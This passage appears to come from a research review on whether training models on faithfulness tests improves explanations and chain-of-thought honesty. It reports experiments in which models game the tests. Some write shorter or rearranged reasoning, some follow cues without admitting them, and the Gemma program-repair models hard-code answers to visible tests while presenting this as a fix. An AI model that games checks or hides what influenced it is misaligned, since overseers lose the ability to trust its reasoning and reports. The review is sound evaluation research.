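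Researchers could also compare models trained from different random starting points. If Hase and colleagues' diagnosis is right, these models should react more alike to masked texts after training on them. If they didn't, the training would have failed to fix the problem. Even if they did, coaching would still be possible, since several models can learn the same trick. A test with a different mask symbol is harder to interpret, because changing the symbol would defeat coaching but also make the gaps unfamiliar again.

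#### Explanations of known quality

Zheng and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They damaged good explanations with random noise, so they knew how a score should rank the results. On their main measure, −1 is a perfect ranking and +1 is a completely reversed one.

When tested with the explanation method Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, ordinary removal scored 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both tended to rank damaged explanations above intact ones. The paper's own score, which relies on fine-tuning with random masks, reached −0.60. On Tiny-ImageNet, another image collection, ordinary removal scored −0.97 for Grad-CAM, which left little room for improvement. Ordinary removal also scored −1.00 on SST2 with an older kind of text network.

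These results count against the idea that random masking only teaches a model to react to gaps, since that reaction would not distinguish good explanations from damaged ones. They don't rule out the star-rating problem. Random noise shifts an explanation's selection away from informative pixels, so a model that simply guesses the label from the remaining pixels would also produce different results for good and damaged explanations.

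### Masked pixels in image training

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, made the before-and-after comparison for images. They set random pixels and small squares to zero in about half of the training batches. Their score is the area between two curves, one for removing the least important pixels first and one for removing the most important first. On Food101, a collection of food photographs, it changed as follows:

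| Explanation | Ordinary training | Training with masked pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient × input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad × input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

The area between the curves for two random orders is zero on average for any network, so the unchanged score for random rankings is not evidence against inflation. The score's design does offer some protection, because a network that lost confidence whenever pixels were missing would lower both curves together and could not raise its score that way. The wrapper, by contrast, raised comprehensiveness even for random words.

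The large gains were in signed explanations, and the curves suggest why. When Brocki and Chung removed pixels with negative scores from the ordinary network's inputs, its output for the predicted class fell immediately, although those pixels supposedly counted against that class. In the network trained with masked pixels, the output rose at first. This is better evidence of repair than the larger area, because the output changed in the direction the explanations predicted.

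Training with larger blanked-out rectangles, a standard way to make networks more robust, did not produce the same rise. The training masks had to resemble the test's masks fairly closely, as we would expect from either repair or coaching. Brocki and Chung also computed new explanations for the newly trained network, so part of the gain may come from a change in the network itself. The new training lowered accuracy by 2 points on Food101 (from 83.5% to 81.5%), 1.5 points on ImageNet and 0.3 points on CIFAR-10.

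The training also changed which explanation method looked best. Signed integrated gradients went from second-worst of nine methods to second-best. Anyone who chooses a method by its removal score therefore needs to know how the network was trained.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to inputs that someone has altered to fool it, such as reviews with misspelled words or misleading synonyms, along with the correct labels. Earlier work by Yoo and Qi (2021) suggested that it raises faithfulness scores. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, tested this on 32 adversarially trained models, covering two types of model, four datasets and four attacks. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average share of words they had to mask, in order of importance, before the model changed its verdict. These are the scores on unaltered texts:

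| Dataset | Model | Before (%) | After, range over four attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews | BERT | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 |
| SST2 film reviews | RoBERTa | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
| Tweets on climate change | BERT | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 |
| Tweets on climate change | RoBERTa | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | BERT | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | RoBERTa | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
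| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | BERT | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 |
| Civil Comments (toxic or not) | RoBERTa | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |

Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect across datasets, but their results show a pattern within each one. All 16 models for detecting toxic comments scored higher, most of them much higher, while the other 16 changed by less than four points in either direction.

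The higher scores do not necessarily mean that the explanations improved. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments were inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic. A good model should therefore keep its prediction, which gives it a low score. RoBERTa never changed its prediction on 86% of these comments, compared with 9% for BERT, although the two were almost equally accurate. A rise in score from 5.0 to 86.9 means that the model now changes its prediction after about an eighth of the words are deleted. It may have learned to treat damaged text as a sign of toxicity, since the adversarial examples were damaged too. This conjecture would explain the rise without any improvement in the explanations.

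Crothers and colleagues therefore propose calling the score "sensitivity to iterative masking". They consider the score useful for comparing explanations of the same model but not for comparing different models.

Training methods unrelated to interpretability can also change these scores. Cutout blanks out part of each training image, and CutMix replaces part of it with a piece of another image. *CutMix* (2019) reports that both made networks much more robust to hidden parts of an image, even though CutMix training includes no blanked-out areas. A more robust network loses less confidence when a tester removes pixels, so its removal score can fall even if people understand it just as well.

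*Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability* (2023) tried to reduce the effect of extra robustness when measuring faithfulness, and also considered how well explanations matched human judgement. Several methods of mixing images still made networks less interpretable, which suggests that robustness does not explain the whole decline.

### Generative language models

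Researchers often test explanations of current language models without first training the models on masked or altered inputs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) evaluates explanations of released Llama, Qwen and Mistral models by replacing the internal representations of selected words with zeros and measuring the change in the probability of the correct next word. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, zeros disturbed an ordinary BERT model much more than its own mask symbol did, by up to 10.45 points of accuracy on SST2. Other models may react differently to zeros, but this result is a reason for caution about tests that use them.

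*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) compares a new model with a standard one by masking the features ranked as important in each. The new model lost more performance, which the paper interprets as stronger faithfulness. Random masking did less damage, which supports the rankings within each model. But the difference between the models could still come from how each reacts to missing features, as Crothers and colleagues warn.

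*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) instead builds masking into a generative model from the start. The model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring text with anywhere from none to all of its words masked. After training on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then 150 billion more, it came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

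The argument about coaching is different for a diffusion model. A film-review classifier receives the mask symbol only in training and tests, so a special reaction to it has no bearing on ordinary use. A diffusion model processes masks whenever it generates text, because it works by filling them in. Its reaction to them is therefore part of the behaviour people want to understand, and a separate process for masked text seems less likely to go unnoticed or to be irrelevant. Masking words in a user's prompt is still different from leaving blanks for the model to fill, so natural edits would be a useful check here too.

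Madsen, Ismail and colleagues also include this kind of training in their definition of faithfulness. An explanation must correctly predict the effects of a specified set of input changes, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in those ways or explicitly prepared for them. Under this definition, training on the test's own perturbation is required rather than suspect. The guarantee covers only the specified changes, and the researchers say it does not make the whole model understandable.

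Even for those changes, the definition can be easy to satisfy. Steerling-8B's importance score for a word is how much the model's output falls when a mask replaces that word, so masking the word again will always match the score. Masking several words together is a harder test, because their separate scores don't add up to the combined effect when one word can stand in for another, as "great" and "superb" can.

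## Experiments that train models on tests of their written reasoning

Researchers can train a model to write chains of thought that score well on a faithfulness test. The model may then rely more on its written steps, which is what the test is meant to detect. But it can also raise its score by writing shorter, vaguer or differently ordered steps, if the test's edits to such steps happen to affect its answers more.

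The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concluded that no existing method reliably improved faithfulness under more comprehensive measures. Several experiments from 2026 show more precisely what improves and what doesn't, because they score the trained models on tests that were not used in training.

### Training on one test at a time

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, did this with a procedure called FaithMATE:

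1. The model writes 40 chains of thought for each question, with enough randomness to make them differ.
2. One faithfulness test scores all of them.
3. The researchers pair the highest-scoring chain with the lowest-scoring one and train the model to prefer the better one. For comparison, they train other copies simply to imitate the highest-scoring chains.
4. The trained model answers new questions, and the researchers score its reasoning on every test.

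They used versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from OpenBookQA, which combines school science with common sense, and LogiQA, a set of logic problems. They left out cue tests because the results depend too much on how a judge recognises a mention of the cue.

Four of the tests corrupt the chain of thought and measure what happens to the model's confidence in its original answer:

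- Early answering cuts off a third of the chain and makes the model answer from the rest.
- The added-mistake test uses another model to replace a word with its opposite, so that the text no longer makes sense. The tested model then rewrites the steps that follow and answers again.
- The filler-token test replaces the whole chain with dots.
- The paraphrase test rewords the first part of the chain without changing its meaning, and the model rewrites the rest.

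score = confidence in the original answer − confidence in that answer after the corruption

Higher scores are better on the first three tests, because damaging the reasoning should affect an answer that depends on it. The best paraphrase score is zero, because harmless rewording should make no difference. The models' average paraphrase scores were below zero, so a rise towards zero is an improvement. However, positive and negative changes on different questions can cancel out, so an average near zero doesn't prove that every answer was stable.

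The two remaining tests leave the chain of thought intact. CC-SHAP estimates how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and, separately, to the chain of thought. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing an outcome among its contributors. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets of contributions, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and −1 if they are exactly opposite. A model that bases its answer on one part of the question and its written reasoning on another gets a low score. CC-SHAP takes about five minutes per question, so Sun and colleagues used it only to evaluate models, not to train them.

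The unlearning test, which Tutek and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the model instead of the text. For each reasoning step, the tester trains a copy of the model to be less likely to produce the step's informative words while behaving about the same on other text. The copy then answers the question again. Sun and colleagues score the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. The test takes about 20 minutes per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for early answering.

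### How much of the gain carried over

Preference training raised the score on the trained test in 29 of 30 settings, and imitation did so in 26 of 30. Scores on the other corruption tests rose much less reliably. Across both kinds of training, they rose in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Random changes would have raised about 36 of 72. With preference training alone, the counts were 21 of 36 on OpenBookQA and 29 of 36 on LogiQA. Even these counts overstate the improvement, because they include rises as small as 0.0001.

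The scores for Llama on OpenBookQA after preference training show how uneven the transfer was:

| Trained on | Early answering | Added mistake | Filler tokens | Paraphrase (best is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.1208 | 0.0966 | 0.1549 | −0.0222 |
| Early answering | 0.1478 | 0.1222 | 0.1538 | −0.0043 |
| Added mistake | 0.1186 | 0.1911 | 0.1628 | −0.0383 |
| Filler tokens | 0.1674 | 0.1384 | 0.1786 | −0.0107 |
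| Paraphrase | 0.1495 | 0.0971 | 0.1752 | −0.0122 |

Training on added mistakes nearly doubled the score on that test, from 0.0966 to 0.1911, a gain of 0.0945. But the early-answering score fell by 0.0022, so the transfer ratio (the audit gain divided by the trained gain) is −0.0022 / 0.0945, or about −0.02. The filler-token score rose by 0.0079, a transfer ratio of about 0.08.

Training on the filler-token test raised scores on two other tests by more than it raised the filler-token score. The filler-token score rose by 0.0237, while early answering rose by 0.0466 and added mistakes by 0.0418, about 2.0 and 1.8 times as much. But the 95% confidence interval for the filler-token gain runs from 0.005 to 0.048, so the ratio for early answering could be anywhere from about 1 to about 9, even before allowing for error in the early-answering gain. Training on early answering, by contrast, left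 the filler-token score almost unchanged, at 0.1538.

#### Why a low ratio is ambiguous

The ratio of −0.02 could be a sign of inflation. The planted mistakes make the text nonsensical, so Llama may have learned to lose confidence when a word doesn't fit, without relying more on its ordinary reasoning.

But the gain on the added-mistake test could also be real. Llama may have become more likely to follow a wrong step to a wrong conclusion, instead of ignoring the step and giving the answer it was already likely to give. It could still answer correctly with a third of its reasoning missing if the remaining steps contained enough information. In that case, the two tests measure different kinds of reliance, and training increased only one of them. The two Iowa mathematics tests diverged in a similar way.

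Sun and colleagues say their experiment measures how far the tests agree under training and doesn't establish whether any of them is valid. Deciding between the two explanations requires other evidence, such as model-written explanations whose faithfulness researchers already know.

High ratios are ambiguous too. The early answering, added mistakes and filler tokens tests all give higher scores when confidence falls, so a model could gain on all three by becoming less confident whenever its reasoning looks damaged. Training that makes a model more confident also lets all three scores rise further, as it does with comprehensiveness.

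A model scores well on the paraphrase test if its answer stays the same when its reasoning is reworded. Paraphrase scores fell in 8 of 12 settings after training on added mistakes, including five of the six that used preference training. Sun and colleagues examined ten of the chains with lower scores and found that the rewording had generally kept the meaning, so bad paraphrases are probably not the cause. The lower scores suggest that training made answers more sensitive to changes of any kind. But for Llama, the paraphrase score fell by only 0.016 while the added-mistake score rose by 0.0945, so general sensitivity probably explains only part of that gain.

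The CC-SHAP scores are also some evidence that the gains were partly real. They rose in 42 of 48 cases after training on one of the corruption tests, although nothing in the training resembled CC-SHAP. The average increases were small, between 0.004 and 0.033, partly because some models had little room to improve. Llama's score on LogiQA, for example, was already 0.98.

#### What changed in the reasoning

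Sun and colleagues also read the chains of thought whose scores rose most in Qwen's answers to OpenBookQA questions. Many had improved on several tests, usually because the reasoning now supported the answer. One question asked what decaying vegetation helps to make possible. Qwen originally wrote that petrol "does not specifically relate to decaying vegetation" but chose petrol engines anyway. After training, it wrote that petrol comes from fossil fuels, which form from decaying vegetation. The early-answering score rose from −0.14 to 0.99, and the new chain would be more informative to readers regardless of its score.

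Other gains may have come from rearranging the text. When asked how we can tell that fur colour is inherited, the model chose "kittens look like their parents" both before and after training. The original chain explained inheritance before discussing the options, and the new one began with the options. The early-answering score rose from 0.00 to 0.96. Sun and colleagues interpret such cases as a reduction in after-the-fact justification. But because the test cuts the chain short, a model can also raise its score by putting the decisive point later in the chain, even if it relies on that point no more than before.

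Eight of the chains improved greatly only on the added-mistake test. Training had mainly cut redundant explanation, shortening them from an average of 899 characters to 730, and all eight answers stayed correct. Concise reasoning may be easier to read, but it also leaves fewer sentences that could contradict a planted mistake.

A higher score doesn't mean the reasoning is true. In another case, the trained model argued that wet brake pads stop a car faster because water acts as a bonding agent, and its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. A faithful account of a wrong answer will contain the model's error, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the test.

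### Merging trained models

Sun and colleagues also merged pairs of trained models by adding together the changes training had made to their weights. The model merged from the Llama models trained on early answering and filler tokens scored 0.3764 and 0.3799 on those tests, more than twice what either model had scored alone. It also scored 0.2264 on added mistakes, higher than the score of the model trained on that test.

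Llama models trained on each of the six possible pairs of tests all scored higher than the original Llama on the three tests that measure a fall in confidence, but worse on paraphrase. Training on the early-answering and filler-token pair lowered the paraphrase score from −0.0222 to −0.0397. For Gemma and Qwen, training on this pair produced the highest early-answering and filler-token scores, again with worse paraphrase scores than the original models.

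Merging may exaggerate a tendency the two models share, because training on early answering and training on filler tokens changed Llama's weights in moderately similar directions. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that merging combines complementary strengths. The models don't react equally to every alteration of their reasoning, since their paraphrase scores worsened far less than their other scores rose. The tables for merged models give only faithfulness scores, so they don't show whether merging reduced accuracy.

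### Training on the unlearning test

Training on the unlearning test improved scores more broadly. Sun and colleagues report improvements on the corruption tests and CC-SHAP in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Scores for early answering and filler tokens improved in every case they counted. Paraphrase was again the exception, with scores improving in only two of six cases on OpenBookQA.

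The LogiQA count leaves out the Llama model trained by imitation, which improved on only one of its five scores. Including it would make the count 24 of 30. The figures for training on corruption tests do include Llama models trained by imitation, so the published comparison is somewhat unfair.

Preference training gives a cleaner comparison because nothing was left out. Training on the unlearning test improved a corruption test in 20 of 24 cases (83%), while training on one corruption test improved another in 50 of 72 (69%). The unlearning test therefore still has an advantage, but a modest one.

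One explanation is that the unlearning test is more demanding. On average, about 95% of the chains it ranked highest also did well on corruption tests, but many chains that did well on corruption tests scored poorly on unlearning. The unlearning test also doesn't alter the text, so a model can't raise its score by reacting to missing or nonsensical words.

For the same reason, the unlearning test is a useful check on training on corruption tests. Unlearning scores improved in 40 of 48 such cases, which is hard to explain if those models had learned only to recognise damaged text. In one of the clear exceptions, preference training on early answering lowered Gemma's unlearning score on LogiQA by 0.066 (confidence interval for the change −0.090 to −0.035).

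### Using a test as a reward

FaithMATE selects from chains that a model has already written. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new chains and moves towards whatever earns the highest reward, so it has more opportunity to find unintended ways to score well on a test.

These experiments have had mixed results. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two scores in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. For the truncation score, they cut the reasoning off at many points and measured how much the probability of the final answer changed. For the verifier score, they had another model answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning and the question, and checked whether the two answers matched.

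The researchers first trained a small Qwen model on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. The truncation score fell on 19 tasks and the verifier score on 17. When they added either score to the reward, the other generally rose as well, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its verifier score just by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers deleted any paraphrase of the question before scoring. A rise in both scores is better evidence than a rise in the trained score alone, because the verifier test, unlike the truncation test, doesn't cut the reasoning short.

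#### Shorter reasoning and fewer corrections

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, got much worse results from the truncation score with a Gemma model trained on logic and number puzzles. As an audit, they added cues to new problems and checked how often the model admitted the influence of a cue that had changed its answer:

| Reward added to correctness | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Swayed answers that admit the cue (%) |
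|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 1,331 | 20.2 |
| None | 1,890 | 18.8 |
| Early answering | 350 | 4.8 |
| Truncation score | 316 | 10.7 |
| Added mistakes | 754 | 16.1 |
| Scrambled steps | 1,762 | 34.0 |

They argue that a model can raise its early-answering score by leaving out useful information. Its answer is then closer to a guess, and a guess changes easily when the tester cuts the text. When models were trained with the early-answering reward, 27% of their chains explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% for models trained with scrambled steps.

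The added-mistake reward discouraged checking. Signs of self-correction, such as the word "wait", appeared in 12% of chains, compared with 18% after training for correct answers alone. On one kind of number puzzle, 31% of steps were trial calculations, compared with 80%. A model that never rechecks its work will carry a planted mistake through to the answer. In a sense it does depend more on its written steps, so the higher score may be accurate, but the model has become worse at reasoning.

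Yu, Chen and colleagues designed the scrambled-steps reward, which compares the probability of the answer when the steps are in their original order with its probability when they are scrambled. Scrambling changes the order of the steps but not their content, so leaving information out is not an obvious way to raise the reward. A frozen copy of the original model calculates both probabilities, so the reward measures how much the order affects the original model's answer, which may differ from how much the trained model relies on it.

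Training with this reward raised the share of swayed answers that admitted the cue from 20.2% to 34.0%, but it also raised the rate at which cues swayed the model from 10.6% to 21.8%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that unadmitted influence rose from about 8% of cases (10.6% × 79.8%) to about 14% (21.8% × 66.0%), so someone monitoring the model would miss more cases of influence after this training.

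The paper reports the audits but not the gain in each rewarded score, so it doesn't provide transfer ratios. The rewards also had different weights, 0.3 for scrambled steps and 1.0 for the older tests. The researchers found that a lower weight made little difference to accuracy with two of the older rewards, but this check doesn't show whether a lower weight would have prevented the fall in admissions.

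The experiments may have found opposite results for the truncation score because they used different models and tasks, or because they used different audits. Reasoning can contain enough information for another model to find the answer and still leave out a cue.

#### A reward that did not raise its own score

In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), a Qwen model follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The researchers gave it a bonus for a correct decision if cutting its reasoning short would have changed that decision. The bonus did not make the model's decisions depend more on its reasoning, so there was no gain that could carry over to the separate audits, where results also did not improve.

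Mendi and Bent traced the problem to the test. Without any reasoning, the original model chose to speak in almost every case, including 98.9% of those where it should have stayed silent. Cutting the reasoning short therefore changed many decisions, and replacing the removed part with meaningless filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the model's apparent dependence on its reasoning came from interrupting its usual format, regardless of content. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning did bring decisions closer to those the model made with all of it, so content still mattered somewhat.

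They also repeated the training for correct decisions from three random starting points. The results differed more between these runs than between the two rewards. This is a reason for caution about small changes in FaithMATE, whose confidence intervals account for variation between test questions but not between training runs.

Requiring correct answers as well doesn't always prevent shortcuts. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) trained models that process images and text, and rewarded an answer only if it was correct and consistent with the chain of thought. Some training examples included a correct caption or piece of reasoning. The models learned to earn the full reward easily by following these aids, and didn't learn to tell valid from invalid reasoning.

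### Controlling the path from prompt to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep the usual reward for success at the task and change how the model learns from it. A cue in the prompt can influence the answer through the written reasoning, where people can see it, or directly, where they can't. Each of their four methods weakens the direct path during training:

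- The update mask prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the program calculates how to adjust the weights.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation alone but stops the model from learning through the direct connections.
- The chain-of-thought gradient lets only the positions occupied by the reasoning contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt in a harmful direction and trains the model to cope with the distortion.

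The researchers measure direct reliance from the answer's sensitivity to small changes in each token:

direct reliance = sensitivity to the prompt / total sensitivity

reliance on reasoning = sensitivity to the chain of thought / total sensitivity

The total covers the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer itself. If their sensitivities are 4, 5 and 1, direct reliance on the prompt is 40% and reliance on the reasoning is 50%.

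These measures closely resemble the training. We would expect a model trained with its prompt blocked or distorted to be less sensitive to the prompt, whether or not its reasoning has become more informative. The training methods generally improved both measures, but these gains are like higher scores on a test the model was trained to pass. The exception was one task where the gradient mask did not reduce direct reliance.

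Jia and colleagues checked the measures on two released models that answered science questions containing cues. One model acknowledged the cue in 89.4% of the answers that the cue swayed and the other in 54.3%, and the sensitivity measures ranked them in that order. With only two models, however, a meaningless measure would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. Another of their measures, based on hiding the chain of thought from the model when it gives its answer, ranked them in the reverse order.

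#### Checks that do not measure sensitivity

The more independent evidence comes from the models' behaviour. In one experiment, a small Gemma model learned arithmetic from problems with a cue saying that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer. The guess was right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to follow the cue but rarely to mention it. All four methods made the model mention the cue substantially more often, and the chain-of-thought gradient also improved accuracy when the cue was wrong.

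The guessed number counted as mentioned if it appeared anywhere in the reasoning, which can happen when a model works out the right answer for itself. So Jia and colleagues also changed the number in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared how each change affected the answer. As ordinary training went on, the number in the prompt gained influence relative to the one in the reasoning. The update mask, gradient mask and chain-of-thought gradient largely prevented this, while FACT did so less consistently.

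In another experiment, Gemma models repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They often cheated by writing a table of the expected answers, which passed those tests but failed hidden ones. After ordinary training or the gradient mask, the reasoning almost never revealed the table. After the other three methods, the reasoning revealed it much more often, but the models still cheated. A language-model judge found the same pattern as a simple search for the table.

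Reasoning that reveals the table can still be misleading about the cheating. In a published example, the reasoning introduces "a corrected version" of the program and then lists hard-coded answers to the visible tests. Someone who read the code would notice the trick, but the prose around it presents it as a fix.

The strongest check used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems without any cues. Jia and colleagues then added wrong cues to 1,000 problems not used in training. They compared ordinary training only with the chain-of-thought gradient, because the two masks required too much computation for a model of this size. The two versions were about equally accurate without cues and followed wrong cues about equally often.

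The two versions differed in how often their reasoning revealed the cue. With ordinary training, both explicit and implicit signs of the cue became less common among answers that followed it. With the chain-of-thought gradient, the rate of implicit signs levelled off at about 90%, and the rate of explicit acknowledgement stayed roughly stable. The gap in explicit acknowledgement between the two versions overstates how much the method improved on the original model, because ordinary training lowered the rate. Neither training set contained cues, so the model can't have learned a stock phrase for admitting them.

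## Experiments that train models to admit what influenced them

Developers can train models to admit when a cue, such as a professor's opinion, has swayed their answer. If a model admits this more often after training on the same cues used in the test, it may have learned to report its influences in general, or only to mention those cues. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models this way in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* and ran several checks that help distinguish these possibilities.

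### Counterfactual simulation training

Their method rewards reasoning that helps a second model, the simulator, predict what the first model would have answered without the cue:

1. The researchers take a question with two possible answers and add a cue to it. The result is a pair of prompts that differ only in the cue, which favours the wrong answer about 80% of the time.
2. The model answers both versions and writes out its reasoning each time.
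3. The simulator reads the version with the cue, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right.
4. If the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it. The copy gets up to ten attempts, and the simulator checks each one.
5. The researchers train the model to write the reasoning that passed and avoid the reasoning that failed. They repeat the whole process for up to six rounds.

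Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the training minimises this quantity:

loss = −R × log p(passing text) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(failing text))

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of reasoning and its answer, and R is the reward weight. R is 5 if the reasoning changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

The reward doesn't penalise following cues, so a model can keep deferring to professors as long as it discloses this in its reasoning. Weighting the reward too heavily can even make the model follow cues more often, because its reasoning usually affects the simulator's predictions only when a cue has swayed the answer. With a weight of 5, the larger models followed cues about as often as before.

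If the cue changed the answer, the rewriting instructions require the new text to argue first for the answer the model gives without the cue, then say that it is changing its answer because of the cue. If the cue had no effect, the new text must say so. After this training, a Qwen model argued for one answer to a question about arson, then wrote of a Stanford professor who favoured the other, "I will defer to his judgment and change my answer".

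A reader learns from this that the professor's opinion mattered. It is less clear that the model first settled on one answer and then abandoned it, since the rewriting instructions take the initial answer from the model's response to the other prompt. The simulator can't check whether the model first settled on that answer. With only two options, the simulator needs only the information that the cue did or didn't change the answer.

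### How much the scores rose

Hase and Potts measure admissions with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

Recall is the share of swayed answers that the simulator correctly identifies. The false positive rate is the share of unswayed answers that it wrongly identifies as swayed. A model that always named the cue as an influence would have a recall of 100%, but its false positive rate would also be 100%, so its G-mean would be zero.

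Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, raised its G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets: the SNLI sentence pairs, two sets of moral questions and a set of legal questions. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the false positive rate stayed below 3%.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. By the formula, the G-mean can be at most 35% when recall is 12%, and it is about 92% when recall is 87% with so few false positives. That would be a gain of at least 57 points, more than the reported maximum of 48. The recall figures may come from a different run, but the improvement is large either way.

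Part of the gain may only reflect familiarity with the task. When the researchers described the test in a Qwen model's prompt, without any training, its G-mean rose by 11 points, compared with 36 points after training. The model could evidently already report some influences, but did not do so until it was given a description of the test. This resembles Koretz's example of the machine-read answer sheet.

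### Withheld cues

The researchers trained with six cues and kept another six for testing. The training cues included two professors' opinions, a tick beside one option and a fake answer key. The test cues included a memory from school, a claim about the model's earlier answer and advice from a ouija board.

For the largest Qwen model, the G-mean on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, rose from 34% to 72% with the trained cues and from 35% to 70% with the withheld ones. The transfer ratio is therefore 35 / 38, or about 0.92. Hase and Potts also trained a smaller OpenAI model on MMLU alone and tested it on other subjects:

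| Questions | G-mean before (%) | G-mean after (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (trained) | 51.0 | 79.1 | – |
| School science | 54.7 | 89.8 | 1.25 |
| Moral questions | 35.8 | 63.6 | 0.99 |
| Medical exams | 24.7 | 71.8 | 1.68 |

The ratio for medical exams may be so high because the model started from such a low score. Even so, these results are good evidence that the models learned more than to comment on particular professors or subjects.

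However, the cues in these audits differ more in content than in form. A ouija board and a professor are both conspicuous additions to the prompt that favour one option, and the formula from the rewriting instructions fits either. High ratios here are therefore little evidence that a model would admit to other kinds of influence, such as the order of the options or a misleading detail in the question itself.

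The training method also affected transfer. One experiment with gpt-oss-120b compared rewriting with reinforcement learning alone, using eight chains of thought for each question. Both methods used the same reward. On withheld cues, the G-mean reached 81% with rewriting but levelled off at around 67% with reinforcement learning, even though the researchers chose the simulator that best suited reinforcement learning.

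Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133. Hase and Potts suggest that longer reasoning already tended to be more faithful, and that reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency. If they are right, the training partly taught the model to write more, which accompanies good explanations but isn't necessary for them. However, rewriting had the advantage of instructions that specified what an admission should contain.

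### Cues against an answer

The gains nearly disappeared when a cue pointed away from an option instead of towards one, such as a fake programmer's comment marking an option as incorrect. With these dissuading cues, the Qwen model's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. The cues changed its answers 18% of the time, compared with 22% for cues in favour of an option, so a lack of influence probably doesn't explain the small gain.

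According to the paper's appendix, the researchers trained the model on four dissuading cues and tested it on the same four with new questions. The model got a perfect score on the training questions but only about 57% on the new ones, so anyone who checked only the training questions would have seen a complete success. The abstract describes this as a failure to generalise to dissuading cues, which sounds as if the model had seen none in training.

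The model apparently memorised the right admissions for its training questions without learning when to make them. The result is not about transfer from one kind of cue to another. Hase and Potts have no firm explanation, but they note that the dissuading cues rely on negation, which language models have handled badly in the past.

### More general questions

The researchers also applied the method to pairs of questions without planted cues. A language model wrote a related question for each original one, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different substance. The researchers kept only the pairs where the simulator and the trained model answered the new question differently, so the simulator had to rely on the trained model's reasoning instead of solving the question itself.

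Training on such pairs improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points, and did not improve it on MMLU. Hase and Potts trained separate models on the two kinds of pair and saw no transfer between them, so a model that had learned to admit the influence of cues did not become easier to predict on general questions.

*Would this change your answer?* cites the contrast between 35 points and 2 as evidence that strong results with planted cues may overstate how well a method works in general. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first figure is a G-mean, the second is plain accuracy, and the general pairs were difficult by design. The lack of transfer is better evidence for the same conclusion.

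Another experiment suggests why general questions are harder. The researchers put the cue in the second prompt instead of the first, so the model had to explain in advance how a cue would affect it. At test time it could only guess which cue to discuss, and it might write about a fake comment when the second prompt contained a professor's opinion. A planted cue is easy to admit partly because it is in the prompt and looks out of place, whereas a general question gives no sign of which of the model's many influences will matter.

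#### Predicting from the answer alone

A simulator's accuracy can rise even if the reasoning is no more informative, because training may change the model's answers too. Hase and Potts therefore ran a control in which the simulator saw the question and the answer but not the reasoning. The reasoning's contribution is the simulator's accuracy with the reasoning minus its accuracy without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same comparison, and Mayne and colleagues calculate simulatability gain with a similar subtraction.

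The four datasets and two kinds of pair made eight settings. In all four settings with cues, predictions from the answer alone stayed about as accurate as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. With general questions, the reasoning's contribution rose on two datasets, from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on one set of moral questions.

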